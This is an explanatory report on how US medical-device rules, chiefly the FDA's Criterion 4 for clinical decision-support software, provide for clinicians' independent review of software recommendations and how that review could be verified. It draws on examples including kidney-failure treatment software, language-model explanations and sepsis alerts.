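# Clinician review of software recommendations: what medical-device regulators require and how it can be verified

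## What independent review is, and whom regulators can hold to it

Clinical decision-support software gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It often runs inside the electronic health record, where it warns of drug interactions, reminds doctors about overdue tests or ranks treatment options. Independent review is the clinician's own check of the basis for a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. The basis is the patient data, sources, logic and validation evidence behind the recommendation. US law lets some of these products reach hospitals without being regulated as medical devices if they meet four conditions. One of them, Criterion 4, is that the maker intends the clinician to be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation.

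For a patient with a suspected infection, software might recommend one drug based on the symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics in the chart. After a doctor signs the order, the chart shows the order, the signature and the time, but not whether the doctor checked the reasons for the recommendation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes almost exactly this function. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA lists the function among those for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements, a stance known as enforcement discretion.

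When a vendor or a regulator writes that the clinician reviews the recommendation, the phrase may refer to any of four things:

- the opportunity to review: the software displays the basis, in a form the doctor can understand and has time to read;
- the act: the doctor looks at it before signing;
- the quality: the doctor would notice if the recommendation were wrong;
- the record: someone can show later that the review took place.

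None of these four guarantees another. A doctor can open the explanation and take nothing in. Ticking a box marked "I have reviewed the basis" creates a record even if nobody read the basis, and a doctor who reads everything carefully before signing may leave no evidence of having read it. The following sections assess each rule by which of the four it covers, and test the claim that device regulators mostly require the opportunity for review and seldom ask for proof that the review took place.

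### The manufacturer, the hospital and the clinician

The manufacturer, the hospital and the clinician could each have a duty relating to independent review. The manufacturer builds the software and writes its labelling. The hospital buys the software, decides whether the explanation opens by default or appears only after a click, and keeps the records. It answers mostly to state licensing authorities, accreditors and the programmes that pay it. Only the clinician can perform the review, and the clinician answers to a state licensing board and, if a patient sues, to a court.

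The FDA regulates device manufacturers. Doctors had worried about federal interference in their work since the hearings on the 1938 Act that still governs medical products, and in 1997 Congress amended the Act to limit such interference. Under section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the Act may limit or interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. The FDA keeps its existing powers to restrict how a manufacturer sells, distributes and labels the device.

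In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit relied on that limit to strike down an FDA ban, by two votes to one. The center, in Massachusetts, used an electric shock device on some patients who injured themselves or attacked others. The FDA had banned such devices for that purpose but left them available for others, such as treating smoking. The majority reasoned that banning one use of an otherwise legal device interferes with the practitioner's choice of treatment. It wrote that this choice is central to medical practice, which the states have traditionally regulated, and that Congress would have to be very clear if it wanted to give a federal agency power over it.

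In 2022, Congress amended the *Banned devices* section of the U.S. Code. The FDA may now ban a device for particular intended uses, and section 396 no longer protects those uses. The ruling on bans is therefore out of date, but section 396 remains in force.

A state can require documented review by clinicians before treatment begins. In this case, before the Center could use the device on a patient, Massachusetts required several practitioners to certify the medical grounds for it, peer review and human rights committees to ratify the treatment, and a state court to find it appropriate. The FDA has no comparable direct authority over a doctor who signs an order without reading it.

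The FDA does have an indirect power over how devices are used. The D.C. Circuit pointed to a separate provision that lets the agency restrict a device's sale, distribution or use to cases where a licensed practitioner authorises it, or set other conditions by regulation. In principle, such a condition might require a manufacturer to build in some proof of review, but the court had no occasion to consider this. The power also covers only devices, so if software falls outside the legal definition of a device, the FDA has no device authorisation to which it could attach a condition. Even for manufacturers, much of what the agency writes on the subject is advice, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

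State licensing boards, by contrast, regulate physicians and not tools. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), advises them on what to expect of a doctor who uses AI. A doctor who follows the software should be ready to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why. In either case, the documentation must reflect how the doctor used the output. For systems too complex to explain step by step, the FSMB still expects the doctor to give a reasonable interpretation of how the output arose and why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

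The document covers whether doctors review a recommendation and record their review, and to some extent how well they review it. A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation must document the reasons, while one who agrees need only be prepared to supply them, even though agreement without examination is surely the case to worry about. The document also has limited force, because delegates from the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted it as guidance (FSMB, 2024), which each board applies under its own state's law. Boards tend to learn of a case only when someone complains. By the FSMB's count, inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, but that figure covers records of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI.

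### Whose intention counts

The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, says a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would likely fall outside FDA oversight. That can change once the same software produces diagnostic output. Intended use also affects how strictly the agency regulates a device. The dissenting judge in the D.C. Circuit case cited a stimulator that applies current to the head. It was in Class II, the middle risk tier, when intended for insomnia or anxiety, but the same machine was in Class III and needed full premarket approval when intended for depression.

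The seller's intent determines a device's intended use. The FDA's regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators may infer that intent from labelling claims, advertising, oral statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. But an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that clinicians use it in some other way.

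This matters for independent review because Criterion 4 is also a test of intent. A manufacturer can design and label software for doctors to check carefully, yet sell it to doctors who never check. The proviso about a firm's knowledge covers devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, so it does not settle what follows if a manufacturer of non-device software knows that doctors aren't reading the explanations. Still, it would be hard to argue that a doctor's inattention alone changes what the manufacturer intended.

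### Automation bias

Clinician review matters because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because nothing prompted them to. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes in full an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which explains that people use the automated cue as a substitute for looking and thinking.

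In the antibiotic example, a doctor commits an error of commission by signing for a penicillin when the patient's allergy appears only in a free-text note that the software did not read. An error of omission might occur when software that usually flags drug interactions misses one, and the doctor assumes that no warning means the prescription is safe. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants made both kinds of error when the software's alerts were wrong or missing.

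A duty to review recommendations addresses only errors of commission, in which a doctor follows a wrong recommendation. When the software recommends nothing, the doctor has nothing to review, so a doctor could faithfully review every recommendation and still miss everything the software missed. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to weigh other information.

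### Why agreement with the software proves nothing

A hospital can easily measure how often its doctors accept recommendations, but this is a poor measure of whether they review them, because a careful reviewer and one who never looks both agree with the software when it is right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong, and three doctors handle the same set.

| Doctor | Recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
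|---|---|---|
| Checks each one and never errs | 950 | 0 |
| Never looks and accepts everything | 1,000 | 50 |
| Never looks and rejects one in twenty at random | 950 | about 48 |

The best doctor and the random one have the same acceptance rate. In general, if *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the share of right ones that the doctor rejects, and *w* the share of wrong ones that the doctor accepts, then

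acceptance rate = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

The hospital observes the left-hand side. It wants to know *w*, and it usually does not know *a* or *u* either. Extreme cases do provide some information. If an independent study has shown that the software errs in 5% of cases like these, a doctor who accepted all 1,000 recommendations has almost certainly accepted some bad ones. This is evidence about quality, but it does not show whether the doctor reviewed the recommendations. No acceptance rate, high or low, proves that review took place.

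Override rates can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. A perfect judge would have overridden it in 25%, so the override rate alone makes participants look vigilant, perhaps overly so. But they rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, which means they followed the AI in roughly 61% of the trials in which it was wrong. Changing how the advice was presented changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often also produced more correct decisions, so better results do not prove better review either.

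Researchers who study reliance on AI also see limits in measuring agreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that agreement measures do not distinguish people who rely on the AI from people whose own judgement happens to match it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or switching. They focus on whether people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the methods are better established than any conclusion about doctors.

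Those methods require knowing what the person decided before seeing the advice and what the right answer was, and an ordinary chart lacks both facts. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both to sort behaviour into four outcomes. A person who was right at first may resist wrong advice or follow it, and a person who was wrong at first may accept correct advice or reject it. The doctor in the example saw the software's choice of antibiotic before making one, and nobody may ever establish which drug was best.

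Reliance on AI can be partly measured even without a record of what each person decided before seeing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates reliance only where the person would have disagreed with the AI, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where no initial decisions exist, the method estimates that disagreement from a control group who handled the same cases without AI, then measures how far the advised group moved towards the AI's answer. This requires known correct answers but no observation of individuals at work, and the result describes the group rather than any one member.

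### Checks before and after sale

Pre-market checks take place before a product goes on sale, and post-market checks while it is in use. The FDA's *CFR* page, its online copy of the federal regulations, links to databases of premarket notifications and approvals, as well as post-market databases of recalls, surveillance studies, and reports of device malfunctions and injuries. This report uses "post-market audit" broadly, to mean any check by a regulator, manufacturer or hospital of how a product in service performs and how people use it.

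A pre-market check can establish that clinicians have the opportunity to review recommendations independently. It can also sample the quality of their review with test users, and the FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4. But it cannot show that a particular doctor will review a particular recommendation a year later. Evidence that doctors review recommendations in practice has to come from actual use, which raises the question of how closely anyone should have to monitor that use.

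Intrusive monitoring here means tracking an individual clinician's behaviour (screen, gaze, keystrokes, personal timing) beyond what the records of care already contain. An electronic health record keeps an audit log of who opened, changed or signed what, and when. Sampling orders from that log is not intrusive by this definition, but installing an eye tracker or recording a doctor's screen is. The distinction is not always clear, because a hospital could use the same log to calculate how many seconds each named doctor spends on each order. It would collect nothing new, but the doctors might reasonably feel watched.

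## The US exemption, worked through the FDA's kidney failure example

Congress created the exemption in section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The section removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including electronic patient records, administrative software and some decision-support software. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law review article, says this was an attempt to clear up confusion by expressly stripping the FDA of jurisdiction. According to the lawyer Bradley Thompson in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, the reasoning for decision support was that the FDA should leave the software alone if a physician has all the underlying information and can double-check the basis for any recommendation,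 because the software is then only supporting the physician's practice.

A software function is exempt if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
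3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them in deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 limit the data the software may use. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the FDA treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses the stream is therefore a device, however well it explains its recommendations. Criterion 3 limits the audience to professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers remains a device.

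Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate an otherwise exempt software function as a device if the agency finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must do this by final order, after notice and a period for comment. The exemption does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for Class III, the highest-risk tier of device.

### How the FDA's reading changed

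The FDA published its first draft guidance on the exemption in December 2017. According to Health Data Management's *FDA extends regulatory reach to low-risk CDS software*, the draft set a stricter test than Congress had, under which the user should be able to "reach the same recommendation" without the software. The statute requires only that the user be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A specialist can often follow the case for a treatment she would not have thought of herself, so the 2017 test, read strictly, would have classified any software that told her something new as a device.

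In September 2019, the FDA issued a second draft that used a risk framework from an international forum of device regulators. It sorted software into products outside the FDA's jurisdiction, devices that the FDA would leave alone, and devices that it would oversee. The FDA received 67 sets of comments. Some commenters wanted it to leave more devices alone, others wanted it to leave fewer alone, and some asked how anyone could explain a machine-learning product well enough for a clinician to review it.

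In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA dropped the risk framework and the proposed enforcement discretion. It interpreted Criterion 3 as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive and software that supports time-critical decisions. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concludes that this significantly narrowed the exemption compared with the 2019 draft.

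The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The statutory criteria have not changed since 2016. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes the revisions as more measured than some had expected. For Criterion 4, the FDA kept its earlier recommendations and added advice on presentation, including that makers should avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first.

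### What the kidney failure software shows the doctor

End-stage renal disease is kidney failure so advanced that most patients need dialysis or a transplant to survive. In section V.B of the guidance, the FDA describes software that takes such a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the medical record and gives the doctor a list of treatment options based on practice guidelines. The FDA assumes that the software meets the first three criteria, then explains what it needs to meet the fourth.

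A kidney specialist might open the list for a 70-year-old man and see peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter, among the options. The software and its labelling identify the intended use, clinicians and patients. The use is not time-critical, and the maker expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. The maker expects this of kidney specialists in general, and nobody has to show that this one, halfway through a crowded clinic, has the time.

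The specialist can also find out which information the software used. The maker identifies the inputs and sets quality requirements for them, so that the software can extract usable data from the record. More generally, the FDA recommends plain-language instructions on how to obtain each input and why it is relevant. If the software relied on a laboratory result from last winter, she may notice.

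She also needs to know where the recommendations come from. For any product, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of three things:

- the general method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning;
- the data behind it, in enough detail for the clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance varied widely or remains untested.

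The kidney software's recommendations are easier to explain than most because they apply published guidelines. The software names the guidelines, which describe how experts developed them and the studies they are based on.

Finally, the output describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option and indicates whether any expected information was missing from his record. This is probably the most useful part for catching a mistake. If the laboratory result that separates two options is missing, the specialist can see the gap and order the test. But the software can flag only information it expects. An old abdominal operation could make peritoneal dialysis difficult, and if the software does not check for past operations, the output will not show a gap. At best, a careful specialist might notice that surgery is absent from the output's list of inputs.

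Only this last part has to appear in the output. The FDA's recommendations allow the rest to appear in "the software or labeling", so a maker could put the intended use, the input requirements and the full description of the method and its validation in a manual that the specialist has never opened. The advice to put decision-relevant information first weighs against this, but it does not specify which items belong on the screen.

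All of this lets the specialist review the recommendations. The example does not cover what happens if she ignores the guideline match and picks the first option. The maker does not have to show that specialists notice wrong options, and the software does not have to record whether anyone reviewed the recommendations.

The list itself is not compulsory either, and the FDA lets makers use another approach as long as the clinician can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Usability testing, in which the maker watches intended users try the product, may be necessary "in some cases". This is the only advice that comes close to measuring how well clinicians review, but the FDA sets no pass mark for it. At a town hall in March 2026, a questioner asked what kind of usability evidence a maker should keep and whether any public standard existed for demonstrating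 adequate independent review. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA answered that it had no specific recommendations on what testing would show that a product meets Criterion 4. It may ask for information on usability testing if it has doubts about a particular product.

### Two products that fail

The guidance also contains examples of software that is a device only because it fails Criterion 4. One ranks treatments for depression using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The FDA says a very similar product, which ranks chemotherapy drugs in the same way, would pass. In both cases the maker identifies the users, the patients and the inputs, and the decision isn't urgent. The chemotherapy product gives the doctor the full study reports with a brief summary of each study's strength, and it shows which studies most closely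 match the patient, but the depression product does neither.

The other suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports summary performance based on cancers detected later. That isn't enough, because the doctor cannot tell what the software took from the record or the radiologist's report, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She also doesn't know whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.

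Criterion 4 tests disclosure rather than accuracy. The depression software would still be the one classed as a device even if it ranked treatments better than the chemotherapy software ranks drugs. Disclosure is fairly easy to check from documents and screenshots before sale, but passing is weak evidence that a product's recommendations are accurate.

### When the software offers only one option

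Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician options to qualify as non-device. At an FDA webinar that October, an official said that a list could have a couple of items or many, but that a lone recommendation to do nothing sounded to her like a single directive, which would fail Criterion 3. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics objected that this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path.

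In 2026 the FDA changed its enforcement but kept its reading of the law. Software that gives one specific output still fails Criterion 3 and is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion, as with the antibiotic software in the previous section. Criterion 4 therefore helps to determine what counts as a device and is also a condition for enforcement discretion for some software that does count as one.

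The shift shows in how the FDA treats software that matches patients to cancer drugs. In 2022, its examples of devices included software that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to name a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance adds an example of non-device software, which uses the same kinds of information to tell the doctor that a patient belongs to the population for which the FDA approved a specific chemotherapy drug. This software doesn't even need enforcement discretion if it meets Criterion 4. It reports a match with the drug's labelling instead of choosing the drug, but a busy oncologist may not notice much difference.

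The FDA used to connect single outputs with automation bias. At the 2022 webinar, an official explained that users who see a single output are more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information than users who see a list. The 2026 guidance keeps the warning about urgency and names the level of automation as a factor under Criterion 4, but it drops the point about single outputs. The FDA may have reasonably decided that an artificial list doesn't protect anyone. Still, the new policy relies on independent review of single outputs, where the agency had previously expected that review to be weakest.

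The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples apply the idea of a single option loosely. One function assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, which could be conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Both options exist, and the software selects the one that suits the patient. Another function shows several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If its probability estimates are wrong, it may not show the doctor the correct diagnosis.

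### Too little time to review

Several of the FDA's new examples have a variant that stays under its oversight. In the three below, the urgent variant fails Criterion 4, according to Faruq and Deoras's slides from the March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

| What the software does | Enforcement discretion | Device under FDA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular events | Risk of future events | Risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
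| Assigns back pain patients to a care pathway | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Predicts outcomes of lung transplants | Deaths and complications at 90 days and one year | Deaths during surgery or in hospital, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The cardiovascular pair is the clearest example because only the prediction period differs. Both versions use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone called BNP, and both could display the same explanation. A doctor who learns that a patient's long-term risk is high can read the explanation, look up the evidence and discuss treatment at the next visit, but one who learns that the patient may have a heart attack before tomorrow probably has to act first. The FDA excludes the short-term version because its user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the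 prediction, however good the explanation is.

In 2026 the FDA removed the exclusion of time-critical decisions from Criterion 3 and moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. Time-critical software still cannot use the exemption, because Criterion 4 still excludes it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) correctly observes that the overall approach is the same, but it describes the exclusion as an addition to Criterion 4. Fulmer and Paulsen's slides from the earlier webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (2022), already list the exclusion under both criteria. The correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

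Urgency fits better under Criterion 4, where the FDA now considers it, because it directly affects whether a clinician can review anything. Criterion 3 concerns whether software supports or provides recommendations, and Congress wrote nothing about urgency there. The change also prevents a misunderstanding about single outputs, since under its new policy the FDA excuses a failure of Criterion 3 but never a failure of Criterion 4.

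### No duty on the clinician and no audit afterwards

Criterion 4 tests the maker's intent, so it places no duty on the doctor. Some of the new examples come close to describing an act of review. In one, the diagnostic software produces output for the clinician to review, revise and finalise. But this is only how the maker intends clinicians to use the output, and the FDA does not claim that it will find out whether they use it that way.

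The FDA does not take responsibility for the clinician's training either. The kidney failure example depends on a specialist with "sufficient time and training", but when a participant in the 2022 webinar asked where clinicians would get that training, an official replied that the agency is not really involved in their initial training.

A maker can decide for itself that its product meets the four criteria. If it is unsure, it can email the FDA, request a formal determination or ask for feedback, but it does not have to do any of these. The FDA might therefore have no file on a product that thousands of doctors use. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that excluded software also does not have to comply with the FDA's pre-market and post-market device requirements. Single-option software under enforcement discretion is formally a device, but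 the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce those requirements for it either.

Congress removed the software from device regulation because a clinician can check its recommendations, but this also removed the post-market system that might have revealed whether clinicians do. If doctors using the kidney failure software stopped reading the guideline match after the first month, no device audit would detect it, and the FDA would have to find out some other way. A hospital might notice, or a court might after a patient had been harmed.

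The agency can still question whether a product enables review, ask for usability evidence, and bring a function back under device regulation if it is likely to cause serious harm. The FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), which the Cures Act required, covers the health effects of a whole class of software outside the device definition and does not replace auditing a product in use.

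Enforcement would be the best evidence of how seriously the FDA takes Criterion 4. A warning letter, in which the FDA tells a company that it appears to be breaking the law, could show how much explanation is too little. Neither the guidance nor the officials at the 2022 and 2026 events cited a warning letter based on Criterion 4. One may exist, since they were not giving an enforcement history, but a developer who wants to know how much explanation is enough has to work from hypothetical examples.

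### Did the FDA add conditions of its own?

Since the first draft of the guidance, critics have accused the FDA of rewriting the exemption. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) argues that parts of the FDA's 2022 reading were narrower than Congress intended. A legal expert quoted in Al-Faruque's *Legal expert* (2022) called the guidance a "disaster" for industry. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, reports that Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the guidance deviated unacceptably from the Act. It adds that the 2026 version has not provoked the same backlash.

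The complaint is persuasive about single outputs. In ordinary English, a colleague who suggests one drug has made a recommendation, and it is hard to find a requirement for several options in the wording of Criterion 3. The 2026 policy removes most of the practical burden on developers but leaves the disputed reading in place. Developers had argued for an exclusion by law, but their protection is now a statement of what the FDA intends, in a document that does not bind the agency.

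The complaint is weaker about Criterion 4. Congress required that the clinician be able to review "the basis" for a recommendation but did not define the term, so the FDA had to interpret it. A clinician can hardly assess a statistical model without knowing roughly what data went into it and how well it performed. The agency also allows other approaches, though critics could fairly reply that few developers will risk one when the examples of failure depend on such fine details. Too much detail also causes trouble. At the 2022 webinar, a participant asked how much information about a machine-learning algorithm would satisfy the criterion and still be practical. The FDA answered that the information should be targeted to the intended user and understandable by that user. A later section covers experiments on whether more explanation makes doctors better at rejecting bad advice.

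### What counts as time-critical?

The FDA has never defined the term. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* raised this about the 2022 version, and Covington reports that the new version leaves the question open. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke suggested that if a clinician needs a certain amount of time to read the relevant literature and decide, a developer could build the algorithm to predict further ahead than that. He asked whether the FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. The official answered that there was no single cut-off, because it can depend on the clinical condition and the part of the health system, among other factors.

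The FDA said in March 2026 that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4, and that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself make software a device. The deciding factor is how quickly the clinician must decide. Twenty-four hours is enough time to reconsider an antibiotic for a stable patient, but a suspected stroke requires a much faster decision.

The guidance's examples are hard to predict from this principle, though. The guidance classifies software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, but doesn't mention how far ahead the software predicts. It doesn't classify software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids as time-critical, although someone presumably has to choose the fluids that day. Sepsis alarms, which the next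 section covers, count as devices. The guidance gives little help to developers whose products fall between these examples.

To let an auditor check Sendak's suggestion without setting a universal number of hours, a maker could state how long a typical user needs to review the basis for a recommendation and how long the clinical decision can safely wait. A small usability study could test the first figure, and clinicians could challenge the second. The guidance doesn't call for either figure. In the kidney failure example, the use is not time-critical and the maker just expects the clinician to have enough time.

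### When a language model writes its own explanation

The guidance lists machine learning among the methods that a maker may need to describe, but Covington criticizes it for not addressing AI. At the March town hall, an FDA official said that software built on a large language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables the clinician to independently review the basis for its recommendations, but he did not explain how anyone would establish that.

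The kidney failure software lists an option because the patient's details meet a guideline's criteria, and its output shows that match, so the explanation is the actual cause of the recommendation. A specialist who doubts the result can work through the criteria by hand. A language model generates both its recommendation and its explanation as text. The explanation may cite a real guideline, quote the correct potassium level and make good clinical sense even if neither the guideline nor the potassium level led to the recommendation. The model might have recommended the treatment because of a stray phrase in a nurse's note, or because the treatment is common in its training data.

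A developer could reasonably say that this doesn't matter if the argument is sound. Human consultants also give tidy reasons for judgements they reached by instinct, and their colleagues assess those reasons. If the cited guideline exists, applies to this patient and supports the treatment, the treatment has good support, whatever happened inside the model. On this view, "the basis" means the evidence that justifies a recommendation, and a doctor who opens the citations and checks them against the chart has reviewed that basis.

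A doctor can check a laboratory value quoted in the explanation, but she cannot see from the explanation that the model overlooked a second value that points the other way. To find it she would have to read the chart afresh, and then the explanation has done little to help her. The mammography example also suggests that the FDA requires more than a justification. That product failed partly because the doctor had no information about the key variables that "influenced" its recommendations, a word that refers to causes. If the FDA applied the same standard to a language model, a plausible rationale would not be enough unless the maker could show that it reflected what drove the output.

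A maker could test this before sale by removing from a set of test charts the laboratory result on which the explanation relies, then running the software again. If the recommendation stays the same in case after case, it probably did not depend on that result in the way the explanation described. The test is imperfect because several good reasons may support the same treatment, so removing one may not change the recommendation. But it does not require observing clinicians, and it can reveal a false explanation that a usability study would miss because users might find the explanation clear.

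A language model can also produce outputs its maker never planned, whereas the kidney failure software can only list options from the guidelines its maker built in. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) found that, across a range of scenarios, two popular models could readily be induced to give the kind of decision support that would make software a device. The study predates the 2026 guidance, so the FDA might now choose not to enforce device requirements for some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like then. Advice for emergencies would still fail Criterion 4. A maker can label its product as not for time-critical decisions, but a doctor can describe an emergency to it anyway. If it answers with a treatment and three citations, she is unlikely to have time to open them.

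## Sepsis alerts: what the FDA can check once software is a device

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works best early, but the first signs resemble those of many lesser illnesses, so hospitals have a use for software that scans patient records and warns of it. The FDA counts these alerts as devices because clinicians rarely have time to review the basis for one before acting. Their makers therefore have duties that the maker of the kidney failure software does not, including testing before sale, reporting harm afterwards and giving inspectors access. If US device law produces any evidence that clinicians review software recommendations, it should do so for sepsis alerts.

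### The Epic model

Epic Systems built a sepsis model into its electronic health record, which many large American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without any FDA review of how well it worked. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those that involved sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from the rest, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it.

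Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so a nurse who closed every alert unread would have been right in about 88% of cases. A hospital that checked only whether dismissals turned out well would have rated her judgement as good. This is the reverse of the problem with acceptance rates described in the first section. The Michigan study tested the software against outcomes and did not set out to measure how carefully anyone read the alerts.

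### What the FDA required of Sepsis ImmunoScore

In April 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no comparable product already on the market. The software uses up to 22 inputs from a patient's record to calculate a score for the risk that sepsis is present or will develop within 24 hours, and assigns the patient to one of four risk categories. It covers only patients in the emergency department or on a ward whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

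In its authorisation order, the FDA (2024) placed the product in Class II and set special controls, which are binding requirements for a whole type of device. Any later sepsis product of this type must also meet them, and its maker must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show substantial equivalence. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), over 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the market by that route.

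Four of the controls concern the people who use the software:

- a human-factors assessment must demonstrate that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly, and interpret its results, in the setting where they will use it;
- the interface must present each output together with the information needed to interpret it, including summaries of the development data and validation results and a description of the inputs and outputs;
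- the labelling must describe situations in which the device may not perform as expected;
- the labelling must also state that nobody should use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it.

The second control is stricter than anything the FDA recommends under Criterion 4. The kidney failure software may describe its methods and validation in a manual, but a sepsis device has to display that information alongside the score. The fullest on-screen explanation therefore goes to the clinicians with the least time to read it. The human-factors control is also stricter because testing is mandatory, whereas the non-device guidance only suggests usability testing in some cases. But the testing only has to show that users can interpret the output, and a nurse who passes in a simulated emergency department may behave quite differently after six months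 of false alarms.

The order also contains a table that matches four risks of the device to the measures that reduce them: errors by the algorithm, bias or failure to generalise to the intended patients, poor or missing input data, and overreliance on the device or misinterpretation of its results. For the first three, the measures include post-market management. For overreliance and misinterpretation, the FDA lists only human-factors assessment, labelling and the technological characteristics of the device, all of which the maker can settle before the first sale.

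The post-market plan has the same omission. The manufacturer must regularly assess how the device performs on real patients, trace the sources of any change in performance since validation, assess what the results mean for safety and effectiveness, and tell users how well the device currently performs. A manufacturer might look at user behaviour while tracing a change, but the order does not require it. The FDA had full authority over the product and named overreliance as a risk to health, yet it did not require anyone to measure overreliance in use. This is fairly direct evidence that device regulators require the opportunity for review and seldom ask for proof.

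Sepsis alarms are devices largely because clinicians lack the time to review them, yet the FDA addresses overreliance partly through a labelling statement that those clinicians should weigh the score against other findings. However, comparing a score with a patient's pulse, temperature and appearance takes less time than studying how an algorithm works, and a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture has begun that comparison.

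### A nurse closes a correct alert

The classification allows sepsis software to include alarms. Suppose the software correctly alerts a nurse at 2:10 p.m. that a 67-year-old woman is in its highest risk category. The nurse has closed eleven false alerts since the morning and closes this one without reading it. A doctor recognises the sepsis and starts antibiotics at 8 p.m., nearly six hours after the alert.

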